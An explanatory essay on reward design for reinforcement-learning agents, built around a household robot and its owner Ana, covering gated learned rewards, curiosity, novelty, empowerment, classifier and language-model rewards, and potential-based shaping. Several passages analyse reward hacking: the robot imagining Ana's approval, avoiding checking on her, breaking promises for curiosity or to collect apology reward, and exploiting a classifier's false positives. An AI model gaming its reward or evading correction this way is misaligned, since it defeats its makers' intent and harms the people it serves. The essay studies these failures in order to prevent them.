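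A possible successor is *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), named after an idea of Geoffrey Hinton's. A "mother" teaches the agent a measure of care during its upbringing and then withdraws. The measure scores each available action, and the agent may choose only among actions that score at least one half, or the best available if none does. Within that set, it picks the action that its own values rank highest. A "reward firewall" prevents the agent's own reward from altering the measure, so the agent cannot learn a more lenient one to get more reward. In one example, someone is about to get poisoned water, there are two steps left, and the only permitted action is to swap the water.

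This design uses the learned measure as a filter, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent tries to maximize it. An agent that only has to pass a threshold has no reason to walk in loops for a higher score, but it can still gain by looking for high-reward actions that the filter wrongly lets through.

The paper also proves a theorem about an agent that learns only from its own return. If two worlds have the same dynamics, rewards and inputs to the agent, and differ only in what harms someone else, an agent with the same starting parameters and learning rule will learn the same behaviour in both. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that such an agent can't be expected to learn to care for others as a by-product. If Ana minds the robot reading her letters but never shows it, and nothing in the robot's reward or inputs reflects it, the robot will behave just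 as it would if she didn't mind.

### Rewarding fantasy

A gated predictor's mistakes are self-confirming because its output becomes the reward and nothing can correct that output while the gate is closed. If the agent also has some control over what it thinks about, it might get the most reward by staying on its dock and imagining Ana smiling.

The imagined smile need not bring much reward for this to happen. Suppose the robot takes five steps to make Ana a cup of tea, and her smile on the fifth brings a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, at the first step. If imagining the smile brings 0.2 on every step, five steps of fantasy are worth about 0.82, so the robot would fantasize instead of making the tea. At 0.1 per step, the fantasy is worth only 0.41, so the robot would make the tea. But if the real smile were twenty steps away, even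 0.02 per step would make fantasy the better choice. Trust takes far longer than that to build, so the robot would be particularly prone to imagining trust instead of building it.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes a dialogue in which a pessimist and an optimist debate whether imagined approval can keep an agent honest when nobody could catch it lying. The pessimist brings up people who write themselves into fan fiction so that their fictional hero can compliment them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon. That is reassuring about people, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour is rare. Part of the reason may be that imagined approval is weak. Byrnes elsewhere describes it as a faint echo of the real thing, and the tea example shows that a weak enough imagined reward loses to a real one that is close at hand.

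The pessimist also argues that people need real-world anchors, meaning experiences of winning approval or getting caught, and that they behave badly in isolation or with unchecked power. Byrnes leaves open whether an artificial agent could do without such anchors. One way to supply them automatically is to let the fixed circuitry override a predictor that has gone unconfirmed for too long. In his model of digestion, a predictor can start enzyme production before a meal, but the fixed circuitry stops it if no food arrives for an extended period. A similar time limit would end the robot's daydream. It would also train the predictor to assign no value to Ana's unseen good mood, which is the decay that the gate was meant to prevent. Byrnes considers when to stop updating a dilemma with no comfortable answer.

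An engineer could also reward what the robot believes but not what it imagines. In a Dreamer-style agent, the predictor's output could count as actual reward only for latent states based on real observations, not for those in imagined rollouts. The robot would then still get a reward for realizing, an hour late, that Ana had complimented it, but not for imagining a compliment. People don't seem to have this separation. Byrnes holds that merely imagining a friend's happiness or suffering can also bring reward or punishment.

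The robot still has a reason to avoid finding things out. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.8 for Ana's mood while she is in the next room. If she is smiling 80 per cent of the time in such situations, looking in on her yields 0.8 on average, so the robot gains nothing by staying away. But if she is smiling only half the time, each look lowers its reward by 0.3 on average. The robot would then do better to stay out of the room, which would also prevent the gate from opening and correcting the predictor.

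Byrnes describes a similar problem in people, who can escape the discomfort of a friend's suffering by looking away and thinking about something else. He suggests that anxiety partly counteracts this by forcing attention back to the friend. The robot's makers could do the equivalent by having it check on Ana at times it doesn't choose.

### How much of this is known about brains

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent shows that a gated, learned reward can work in a small grid. The brain may use one too, but this is still a hypothesis. Byrnes considers the wired-in detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning rates, and calls the specific social circuits much more speculative. These ratings are his own judgement and don't come from an experiment on the complete circuit.

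He places the predictors in small clusters of neurons, mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions, with dopamine probably carrying the supervisor signal. He has not located the signal that would mark a thought as being about another person, but his best guess is a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He suggests searching for it by finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing its outputs and studying each target. For the gate, he lists several ways the brain could set a learning rate to zero and says he doesn't know which it uses. The prediction that the unseen spider stays frightening depends on that gate or something that does the same job.

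The more familiar evidence is behavioural. People care about others whom they will never see and who could never reward or punish them. *Reward Function Design* includes a thought experiment from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) in which an all-powerful being offers someone a small bubble tea for their spouse if they let it vaporize a planet of happy aliens. Nobody will ever know, and the aliens are too far away for any signal from them to arrive. Byrnes expects most people to refuse because, he says, the thought of the aliens' suffering triggers a penalty as real as the pain of a stubbed toe. The penalty would come from a compassion circuit that was trained around people who were physically present. A learned value that has never been corrected could produce the same refusal, so the example is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it.

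Byrnes has since revised the lesson he drew from this case. He had come to associate paused updating with kindness, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he writes that pausing on its own leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The case of the aliens is different because the reward function responds to the right thing, the belief that they are happy. The robot's gate would preserve a reward for the sound of Ana's laugh just as well as a reward for her trust.

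## Rewards computed from the world model: curiosity, novelty and control

The gated predictor can only extend a reward that the robot's makers have built in. But a robot can also compute a reward from its world model alone, without a detector for any particular thing. It might reward itself for finding situations that the model predicts badly, reaching states it has rarely met, or reaching states where its actions make a large difference. Engineers mostly use such rewards to make an agent explore before it has a task, hoping it will learn a world model good enough for later tasks. These rewards take the latent state as input, so they can apply to Ana's trust as easily as to the position of a chair.

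### Curiosity and the noisy television

The oldest curiosity reward, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is the size of the model's prediction error:

$$R_{\text{error}} = \lVert \hat s' - s' \rVert$$

Here $\hat s'$ is the next state the model predicted and $s'$ is the one that followed. Suppose the robot has never pressed the switch on the kitchen lamp. Its model predicts 0.5, where 1 means lit and 0 means dark. The robot presses the switch, the lamp lights, and the robot receives a reward of 0.5. After a few presses the model predicts 1, the reward falls to 0 and the robot has no more reason to press the switch.

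Now suppose the lamp is faulty and lights at random on half of all presses. If the model predicts $p$, the error is $1-p$ when the lamp lights and $p$ when it stays dark. The average is 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so the robot can collect an average of 0.5 per press forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen full of static that an agent could watch indefinitely without learning to predict it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the problem by distinguishing two types of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which experience cannot remove. Prediction error mixes the two. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) added a television that the agent could control to a simulated maze, and the agent's learning slowed drastically.

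One remedy is to measure prediction error only in features that help the model infer which action the agent took, which excludes static that the agent cannot affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent holds the TV's remote control, because its own button presses then cause the noise. An older remedy, also Schmidhuber's, is to reward the reduction in error after each training step instead of the error itself.

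*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several of these rewards in a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent rewarded for raw prediction error had an error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give 7.07, so the model had learned essentially nothing about them. An agent rewarded for progress had an error of 2.94, which was still worse than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random.

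Bhaskara and Wang say that rewarding progress did poorly because progress was measured from a single observation, which is very noisy. With the faulty lamp, the robot can also earn reward without learning anything that will help with the next press. If the model predicts 0.5 and then moves its prediction to 0.55 after the lamp lights, its error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the robot earns 0.05. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and rewards only the error above that estimate. For the lamp, this reward eventually falls to $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The agent using this method scored 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent that was given the true noise level. The test was very simple, though, because it used an open grid where even random movement leads to the learnable half fairly often.

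Disagreement avoids the problem by another route. The agent trains several models and rewards itself where their predictions differ. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use the variance of $K$ predictions $\mu_k$ around their mean $\bar\mu$:

$$R_{\text{disagree}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

Early on, five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the faulty lamp, which gives a reward of 0.1. Each model trains to minimize its squared error, which for a lamp that lights half the time means predicting 0.5. After enough presses, all five models predict about 0.5. Each is still wrong by about 0.5 on every press, but the reward is close to 0 because disagreement measures only how much the predictions differ from one another.

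Sekar and colleagues show that disagreement approximates information gain, which is how much the agent can expect the next observation to tell it about the correct model $w$:

$$I(s'; w \mid s,a) = H(s' \mid s,a) - H(s' \mid w,s,a)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen, and the second is the part that would remain if it knew the correct model. If the robot knows that a lamp either always lights or never does, and considers both equally likely, a press is worth $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If it knows that the lamp lights at random half the time, a press is worth $1 - 1 = 0$.

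An agent can also use disagreement in imagined rollouts, because it can compare several predictions without acting. It can calculate a prediction error only after seeing what happened, when the situation is no longer so new. Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, learns in imagination to seek out situations where its models will disagree. Across 20 control tasks with camera images, it explored without task rewards, and once it received the reward functions it almost matched an agent that had had them throughout. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a more recent system, DySCOVER, which uses a curiosity signal from a world model to help a robot gather images that improve its vision.

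In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested seven exploration rewards in the same DreamerV2 agent, with random distractors that the agent's actions could trigger. On three puzzles in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, the agent kept succeeding only with plain disagreement and with their own ensemble reward. With the other five, successes fell almost to zero. Disagreement did lose some of its coverage when a simulated four-legged robot explored a maze with a distractor. Their reward also corrects another weakness of plain disagreement, which gives the full reward every time an imagined rollout returns to the same unexplored place. Theirs subtracts what the earlier steps would already have revealed.

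### Novelty, from visit counts to objects

A novelty reward depends on how familiar a state is, however well or badly the model predicts it. With few enough states the agent can simply count. GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025), in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, use

$$R_{\text{count}} = \sqrt{\frac{T}{N + 0.001\,T}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried a particular behaviour in a particular state. After 1,000 steps, something the robot has never tried is worth 31.6, something it has tried 9 times is worth 10, and something it has tried 99 times is worth about 3.2. What matters is the share of all attempts, so the reward pushes the agent to spread its attempts evenly.

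Counting fails with camera images because no two are exactly the same. The usual substitute is a reward equal to the distance in latent space from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the stored ones. Suppose the robot's latent states were single numbers, its memory held 1, 2, 3 and 9, and $k$ were 2. A state at 2.5 would earn 0.5, while a state at 7 would earn 4, because its second-nearest neighbour is at 3.

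Any such measure depends on how the world model encodes its inputs. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) rewarded a DreamerV3 agent for rare latent codes. It took the least varied actions and saw the least varied scenes of the agents they compared. A few dimensions of its latent code kept changing anyway, so the agent could earn the reward without going anywhere new.

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting at the level of objects. Their agent represents a situation as a list of items with attributes, such as a potion that is "on the floor" or "in inventory". A behaviour consists of an item and a new attribute for it, and the world model only has to predict the probability that the change will succeed. The agent searches ahead in this model for combinations it has rarely tried. When someone later gives it a goal, the agent finds the sequence of changes most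 likely to achieve it.

In crafting games and MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles that are hard to explore, the agent needed about a tenth as much experience as DreamerV3, even though DreamerV3 could use the same objects and behaviours. After 200,000 frames in a sandbox with only the count reward, the agent also did well on new tasks almost immediately. After similar practice, DreamerV3 earned no meaningful reward with the same amount of experience, whether it explored by counts or by disagreement. It transferred well only when its practice included a reward for using the items.

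This is novelty applied to abstract states, but someone has to supply the abstraction. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote the mapping from the game to its objects by hand, then showed that a network could learn it from 100,000 examples labelled by the handwritten mapping. "Study door: unlocked" would fit this scheme well, but "Ana: trusts me" would need labels from someone who already knew when Ana trusted the robot. The scheme also allows only discrete attributes, so it could not represent her trust growing gradually.

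### Control over what happens next

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over its next state. It treats the agent's action as a message and the resulting state as the signal that arrives, and asks for the channel capacity, the largest number of bits that can get through:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\omega}\; I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here $\omega$ is the set of probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, and $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$. Suppose the robot is in the hall and can try any of four doors. If all four open, each leads to a different room and the robot's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If Ana has locked two of them, the robot stays in the hall when it tries either one, so there are three distinguishable outcomes and empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the floor were so slippery that the robot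 ended up in a random room whatever it tried, its empowerment would be 0.

Skill discovery applies the same idea to longer behaviour. The agent picks a skill number $z$ at random and acts on it for a while, and a classifier $q$ then tries to tell from the resulting states which number it picked. In the well-known method DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), the reward is

$$R_{\text{skill}} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

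where $p(z)$ is the chance of picking that skill. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran DIAYN with 50 equally likely skills. A classifier that gives the right one a probability of 0.5 yields $\log_2(0.5/0.02)$, or about 4.6 bits, while one that can only guess yields 0. The agent therefore learns skills with recognizably different results.

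Mantiuk and colleagues compared a reward for control (empowerment) with a reward for curiosity (information gain) in a grid that contained deadly lava and slippery ice. They first used a simple agent with a table of predefined states. The agent discovered the most states in 10,000 steps when rewarded for information gain, but it often died by slipping into the lava, because it kept returning to the ice to learn slides it could never predict. When rewarded for empowerment, it never left its starting state. The sum of the two rewards worked better, and the agent explored most of the grid while avoiding places it had learned it couldn't control.

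A DreamerV3 agent showed the same pattern less clearly. With empowerment alone, it explored its starting room but never got through the gap into the rest of the grid. Mantiuk and colleagues also let agents explore worlds with and without hazards and randomness, then tested them on new layouts with an external reward. Novelty and information gain did better in predictable worlds, while empowerment did better in random ones. Combinations of empowerment and information gain generally matched or beat either alone. In the predictable worlds, the empowerment agent tended to settle in a "comfort zone" far from walls and lava, where it still had many possible moves.

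In random worlds, the information-gain agent became fixated on walls that moved unpredictably. The Dreamer version of the reward compared the latent state before and after each observation, and a wall that jumps at random changes that state every time. The reward therefore behaves much more like prediction error than like disagreement between models. This result does not contradict the lamp calculation, which used a different measure.

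### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

These studies used different agents and tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of reward mattered. Keller and colleagues put 24 intrinsic rewards (nine based on curiosity, four on novelty and eleven on control) into a common DreamerV3 framework. They combined these rewards with three ways of learning the latent state: DreamerV3's usual reconstruction, predicting the encoder's code for the next observation, and matching the latent state to the encoder's code for the current observation.

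The agent learned an exploration policy from the intrinsic reward in imagined rollouts, and a separate policy for the test task from predicted task rewards. No intrinsic reward could directly alter the latent state, so each one shaped the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. During exploration, the task reward could not directly alter the latent state either.

Keller and colleagues let the agents that used standard DreamerV3 explore for 1 million steps, then tested them on 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies stand, walk, swing and balance. The agents received their joint positions as input and practiced the tasks only in imagined rollouts. Many of the 24 rewards led to scores as high as those of an agent trained on the task reward from the start.

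The results were much worse in Craftax Classic, a survival game in which the agent sees images and must gather materials to make tools, which it needs to gather better materials. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51 per cent of the task-trained score. Plain prediction error did very well, but many novelty and control rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit. Craftax requires the agent to discover long sequences of dependent steps and has no smooth physical dynamics for the model to exploit.

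Curiosity was the strongest family overall, particularly with image reconstruction. Keller and colleagues ranked all the methods from 0 to 100 in six settings, then averaged the four best in each family, using whichever way of learning the latent state worked best for that family. Curiosity scored 83, novelty 65 and control 53. This comparison favours curiosity over novelty, because it uses the best four of nine curiosity rewards but all four novelty rewards. Control came last even though its best four were chosen from eleven. But several of the control rewards were rough approximations, including an empowerment reward computed without searching for the best action probabilities, so the result is weaker evidence about empowerment itself.

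More elaborate rewards often did worse. Keller and colleagues measured the gain from exploration after further practice as a percentage of the task-trained score, averaged across nine settings. The gain was 19.8 per cent with plain disagreement and 10.7 per cent with the more complex reward from Joseph and colleagues, who had found theirs clearly better in their own tests. But Proto-RL, a novelty method that learns its own features, gained 25.8 per cent, more than any of the curiosity rewards in the comparison.

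The most striking result in Craftax came from Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies two measures of novelty. The short-term factor is high if a state differs from those the agent has just visited, and the lifetime factor is high if the state has been rare over the agent's whole life. To estimate lifetime rarity, the agent trains a network to copy the output of a fixed random network, and the copying error is small for familiar states. If a state has a lifetime factor of 3 and is new in this episode, with a short-term factor of 1, the reward is 3. If the agent lingers and the short-term factor drops to 0.2, the reward drops to 0.6, but it rises again when the agent returns after an absence.

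Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience from this exploration and trained a new task policy on Craftax for 500,000 steps. It scored 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. This is a sixfold saving in steps on the task, but it doesn't count the 5 million steps of exploration. The approach therefore saves experience only if several tasks can share the same world model.

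Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up helps because it uses memory over two timescales, which suits a game where progress builds on earlier progress. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Never Give Up's short-term memory covers at most 15 steps during imagined rollouts. Joseph and colleagues had found rollouts of that length too short for a purely short-term novelty reward to be useful, and multiplying such a reward by a disagreement reward generally worked worse than using disagreement alone.

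More practice in imagination did not always help either. Keller and colleagues trained the task policy inside the frozen world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before training it in the real environment. In a walking task with camera images, more updates improved both the policy's first attempts and its later learning. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first attempts but made later learning worse. With 500,000 updates, the first attempts improved no further and later learning was much worse.

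They attribute this to the world model being accurate for familiar situations but poor for the ones that came next in the game. More training made the policy better at exploiting situations the model already predicted well, and less likely to depart from them. A robot that trained for too long on its first week with Ana could likewise become very good at handling that week's routine but slow to adjust when she changed it.

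### Indifference to what a state means

Rewards of this kind can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents rewarded only for curiosity outscored random play in 70 to 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, depending on the features they used. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns reward by creating new patterns, while losing all one's lives brings back the opening screen, which the agent can already predict. The researchers point out that game designers are good at arranging new sights to lead players through a game. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. But where exploration had little to do with the score, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

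Ana's flat isn't designed to make the most interesting action also the kindest. If the robot has never broken a promise to her, its models' predictions will probably differ more about her reaction to a broken promise than to a kept one. Rewarding this disagreement therefore encourages the robot to break a promise as an experiment. Once the predictions agree, the robot gets no disagreement reward for either keeping or breaking a promise.

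The count reward is no better. If the robot applied it to states alone, and Ana had trusted the robot on 991 of 1,000 days and distrusted it on the other 9, a day of distrust would earn the robot about 10 times as much reward as a day of trust.

Empowerment rewards the robot for having Ana's trust when that gets doors opened, but stolen keys would also give it 2 bits in the hall. Skill discovery would equally reward a skill that reliably pleased her and one that reliably upset her, as long as the classifier could tell them apart. Mantiuk and colleagues combined rewards, and this kept their agent out of the lava because lava took away its control over what happened next. The same combination might not stop the robot from upsetting Ana, since that might not reduce its control.

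Curiosity may draw a robot towards people because they are hard to predict, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer their trust to their distrust. If the two labels were swapped in the robot's world model, but its predictions, visit counts and the effects of its actions stayed the same, its rewards for curiosity, novelty and control would not change. To make the robot prefer trust, its makers would have to pick out that state and attach a reward to it.

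## Attaching a reward to a chosen abstract state

The reward for trust could be a single line of code. Suppose the robot's latent state $z$ is a list of 2,048 numbers. Its makers want to add

$$R_{\text{trust}} = w\,g(z)$$

where $w$ sets the size of the reward and $g$ is a function that returns 1 when the latent state represents Ana as trusting the robot, and 0 otherwise. The hard part is finding $g$. The code can look up the 731st number in the list, but the number has no label to say whether it stands for trust, the time of day or nothing in particular. It got its meaning during training, and a second robot with different random starting weights would probably store the same fact somewhere else, perhaps across hundreds of numbers.

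This is the same grounding problem the genes face with a hidden spider. In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. The remark has to trigger an innate reaction, although the genes could not specify in advance which neurons would represent the remark. A learning algorithm can find the connection only if it has a source of correct answers. Engineers face the same problem, but unlike evolution, they can inspect a finished world model and label examples by hand.

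### A classifier on the latent state

The most direct method is to collect latent states, label them, and train a small network to predict the label. This network is called a classifier, or a probe if it is very simple, such as a weighted sum of the latent numbers. *DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to improve a robot arm's skill with drawers, sliders and lights.

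The researchers first trained a world model on six hours of simulated play, with no rewards or task labels. They then took 50 demonstrations of each skill and trained an initial policy to imitate them. The demonstrations also had labels marking the frames in which the task was complete. The world model's encoder turned each frame into a latent state, and a classifier learned to predict from that state whether the task was complete. Finally, the policy practised in imagined rollouts, where its reward for each action was the classifier's estimated probability that the task was complete in the next latent state.

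Average success over eight tasks rose from about 55 to 84 per cent without further practice in the simulator. A rival method that started from the same kind of policy, used the same world-model encoder and received the true success signal needed about 2.5 million simulator steps in total to do as well. A version of the rival method that worked from raw images needed about 8 million, which suggests that the latent state made the skills easier to learn.

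In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) reused these classifiers with a frozen policy that turns random noise into actions. They trained a small module to choose noise that would lead the policy to better actions. The reward was 1 on each imagined step where the classifier predicted success and 0 on the others. A rollout ended once the classifier was more than 90 per cent confident of success, so that the module could not keep collecting reward for a drawer that was already open.

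Training a separate module for each of eight tasks raised average success from 63.7 to 79.8 per cent. A single module that learned the tasks one after another ended at 74.8 per cent. On a real robot arm, success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points from starting rates of 50 to 55 per cent. Using the classifier only to pick among 25 candidate actions, with no learning, raised the simulated average to only 65.1 per cent, because the classifier could not pick an action that the policy never proposed.

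A policy can also learn to reach latent states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Both teams therefore penalized actions that strayed too far from the original policy's. When Tharwat and colleagues made this penalty ten times weaker, the module was prone to shortcuts that worked only in imagination. The method also needs an accurate world model. On a second set of tasks, policies that imitated a different model's imagined replays succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.9 per cent for policies that imitated the real demonstrations. The researchers did not train a classifier on that model.

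An annotator can see whether a drawer is open, but not whether Ana trusts the robot. The robot's makers might label the moments when she hands over her keys, or ask her each evening whether she trusts it. The classifier would then learn whatever the labeled moments have in common, which might be trust or might be that Ana was in a hurry. Byrnes describes the same weakness in animals. In his account, a newly hatched gosling has a crude innate detector for mother-like objects, which supplies the labels for a learned detector for a few hours. The learned detector then stops learning permanently. It usually learns to recognize the mother, but a gosling without one may learn to follow an object such as a boot and keep following it throughout its childhood.

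False positives also matter more when the state is rare. Suppose the classifier gives a positive output in 90 per cent of the moments when Ana trusts the robot and in 10 per cent of the others. If she trusts it half the time, 90 per cent of the positive outputs are correct. If she trusts it a tenth of the time, as she might in the first weeks, only half are correct. The robot would then get as much reward from mistakes as from trust, even before it had learned to seek out the mistakes.

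Chandra and colleagues also tried a method without a classifier. They gave the world model the simulator's record of the scene during training, decoded that record from the latent state, and applied a handwritten rule to it. This often worked better than the classifier. The method would suit a reward for an open drawer, because the simulator records the drawer's position, but no simulator has a record of Ana's trust for the world model to learn from.

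### Rewards from a language model

A language model has learned from text how people use the word "trust", so it might be able to link the word to the situation. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) asked GPT-4 to write reward functions from a description of each task and the simulator's source code. It trained a policy with each function, sent GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for better versions. After several rounds, GPT-4's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

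*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used a language model as a judge instead. The language model read pairs of captions from the dungeon game NetHack and chose the more promising event in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself.

Recent work has extended the code-writing approach to teams. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a language model writes a program that returns between 1 and 12 named terms for each agent. With $n$ agents, the training reward for agent $i$ is

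$$R_i = \frac{R_{\text{task}}}{n} + \text{clip}_{[-c,\,c]}\Big[\sum_k b_{k,i}\Big]$$

where $b_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th term for that agent and the clipping keeps their sum between $-c$ and $c$. The limit $c$ is 8 in the cooking game Overcooked, so terms of 5, 4 and 2 would add 8 to the reward instead of 11. The researchers choose between programs by the task reward alone, which stops a program from winning simply by being generous. But the limit applies to single steps, so over 100 steps a bad program could still add up to 800.

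*GARDEN* (2026) looks for one program that works across tasks with the same rules but different layouts or team sizes. A household robot would need something similar, since its makers cannot write a new reward for every flat. The program can keep a limited memory, which it clears at the end of each episode. If an episode lasted one day, a promise the robot broke on Monday would no longer count on Tuesday.

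These programs can use only the quantities the environment provides. A language model could write "add 1 if Ana trusts the robot" in any programming language, but the program would still need a variable for whether she does. A judge like the one in *Motif* avoids this by working from descriptions. From a caption such as "Ana left the robot her keys and went on holiday", it could infer that she probably trusts the robot. But it would have only the information in the caption, which would be limited to what the robot's sensors had picked up. Its most practical use may be to label thousands of recorded moments cheaply, so that a classifier can learn from them.

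### Searching for a reward

The makers could also leave the choice of reward to a search. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward as

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate reward functions, $h$ is the whole history of an agent that learns from $R$, and the fitness $F$ is the designer's own score for that history. The best reward can differ from the fitness. In one of their examples, an agent lived in a small grid with food and water in different places and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Fitness counted only the time the agent spent not hungry, but the best reward function also rewarded it for not being thirsty, because this helped it learn within its limited lifetime.

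This separation could help with trust, because the fitness measure is allowed to be slow and expensive. The makers could interview Ana at the end of each month and use her answers as the fitness, even though a monthly interview would be nearly useless as a reward for individual actions. But each candidate reward would take a month to test, so twelve would take a year, and Ana would experience the effects of every bad one.

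Faster searches for a reward function require a simulator. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved small reward programs, some of which helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. *Eureka* runs a similar search but uses GPT-4 to write the new variants.

If the reward is a neural network, the search can use calculus instead of trial and error. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) introduced a method of this kind that uses meta-gradients. The agent's policy has parameters $\theta$ and its intrinsic reward has parameters $\eta$. The agent first updates its policy from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the task reward and the intrinsic reward together. The method then works out how a small change in $\eta$ would have altered the task return $J$ after that update:

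$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}$$

Suppose a slightly larger reward for keeping promises would have raised a policy parameter by 0.1 per unit of reward, and each unit of that parameter adds 2 to the task return. The product, 0.2, is positive, so training raises that reward. If the agent has never received task reward, it has no evidence about the first factor, and training cannot produce a useful intrinsic reward.

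In a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran tried to solve this starting problem with a novelty bonus. Their agents played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give one another hints. The bonus was the error in copying a fixed random network, which Never Give Up also uses to measure rarity. The researchers hoped it would help the agents score enough points for the learned reward to start improving.

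Over ten runs, agents with the task reward, the learned reward and the novelty bonus scored higher than agents with the task reward alone (p = 0.013). They also scored higher than agents with the task reward and the learned reward (p = 0.011), which had done no better than agents with the task reward alone. But they did not differ significantly from agents with the task reward and the novelty bonus (p = 0.061), which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the learned reward. The best combination gave the learned reward a weight of 0.01, the lowest in the search, and the other two 0.495 each. Jayakody and colleagues have not yet analysed what the learned reward responds to, so the experiment is weak evidence that it captured anything about the other players.

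Most designers adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this can overfit the reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They found the same overfitting when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to score each action in each state by how good it seemed in isolation, although the agent maximizes total reward over time.

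The robot's makers could easily make this mistake. They might assign a reward of $-0.4$ to breaking a promise and 0.5 to a sincere apology. Each seems reasonable by itself. But with a discount factor of 0.9, breaking a promise and then apologizing is worth $-0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the robot gains by doing both as often as it can.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

One way of adding reward rules out profitable cycles like this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the theory, which goes back to a theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer gives every state a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

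$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted total of these additions is

$$[\gamma\phi(S_1) - \phi(S_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\phi(S_2) - \phi(S_1)] + \cdots = \gamma^{T}\phi(S_T) - \phi(S_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, or never ends and the potentials are bounded, only $-\phi(S_0)$ remains. The agent's choices cannot affect its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

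Suppose the makers set the potential to 2 while Ana trusts the robot, and to 0 when she doesn't or when the episode ends. The robot starts in the hall without her trust, earns it, and goes to the dock as before. Charging still gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Robot earns Ana's trust | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.800 |
| Ana unlocks the room | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.180 |
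| Robot drives to the dock | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.162 |
| Robot charges, episode ends | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.458 |
| Total | | 0 |

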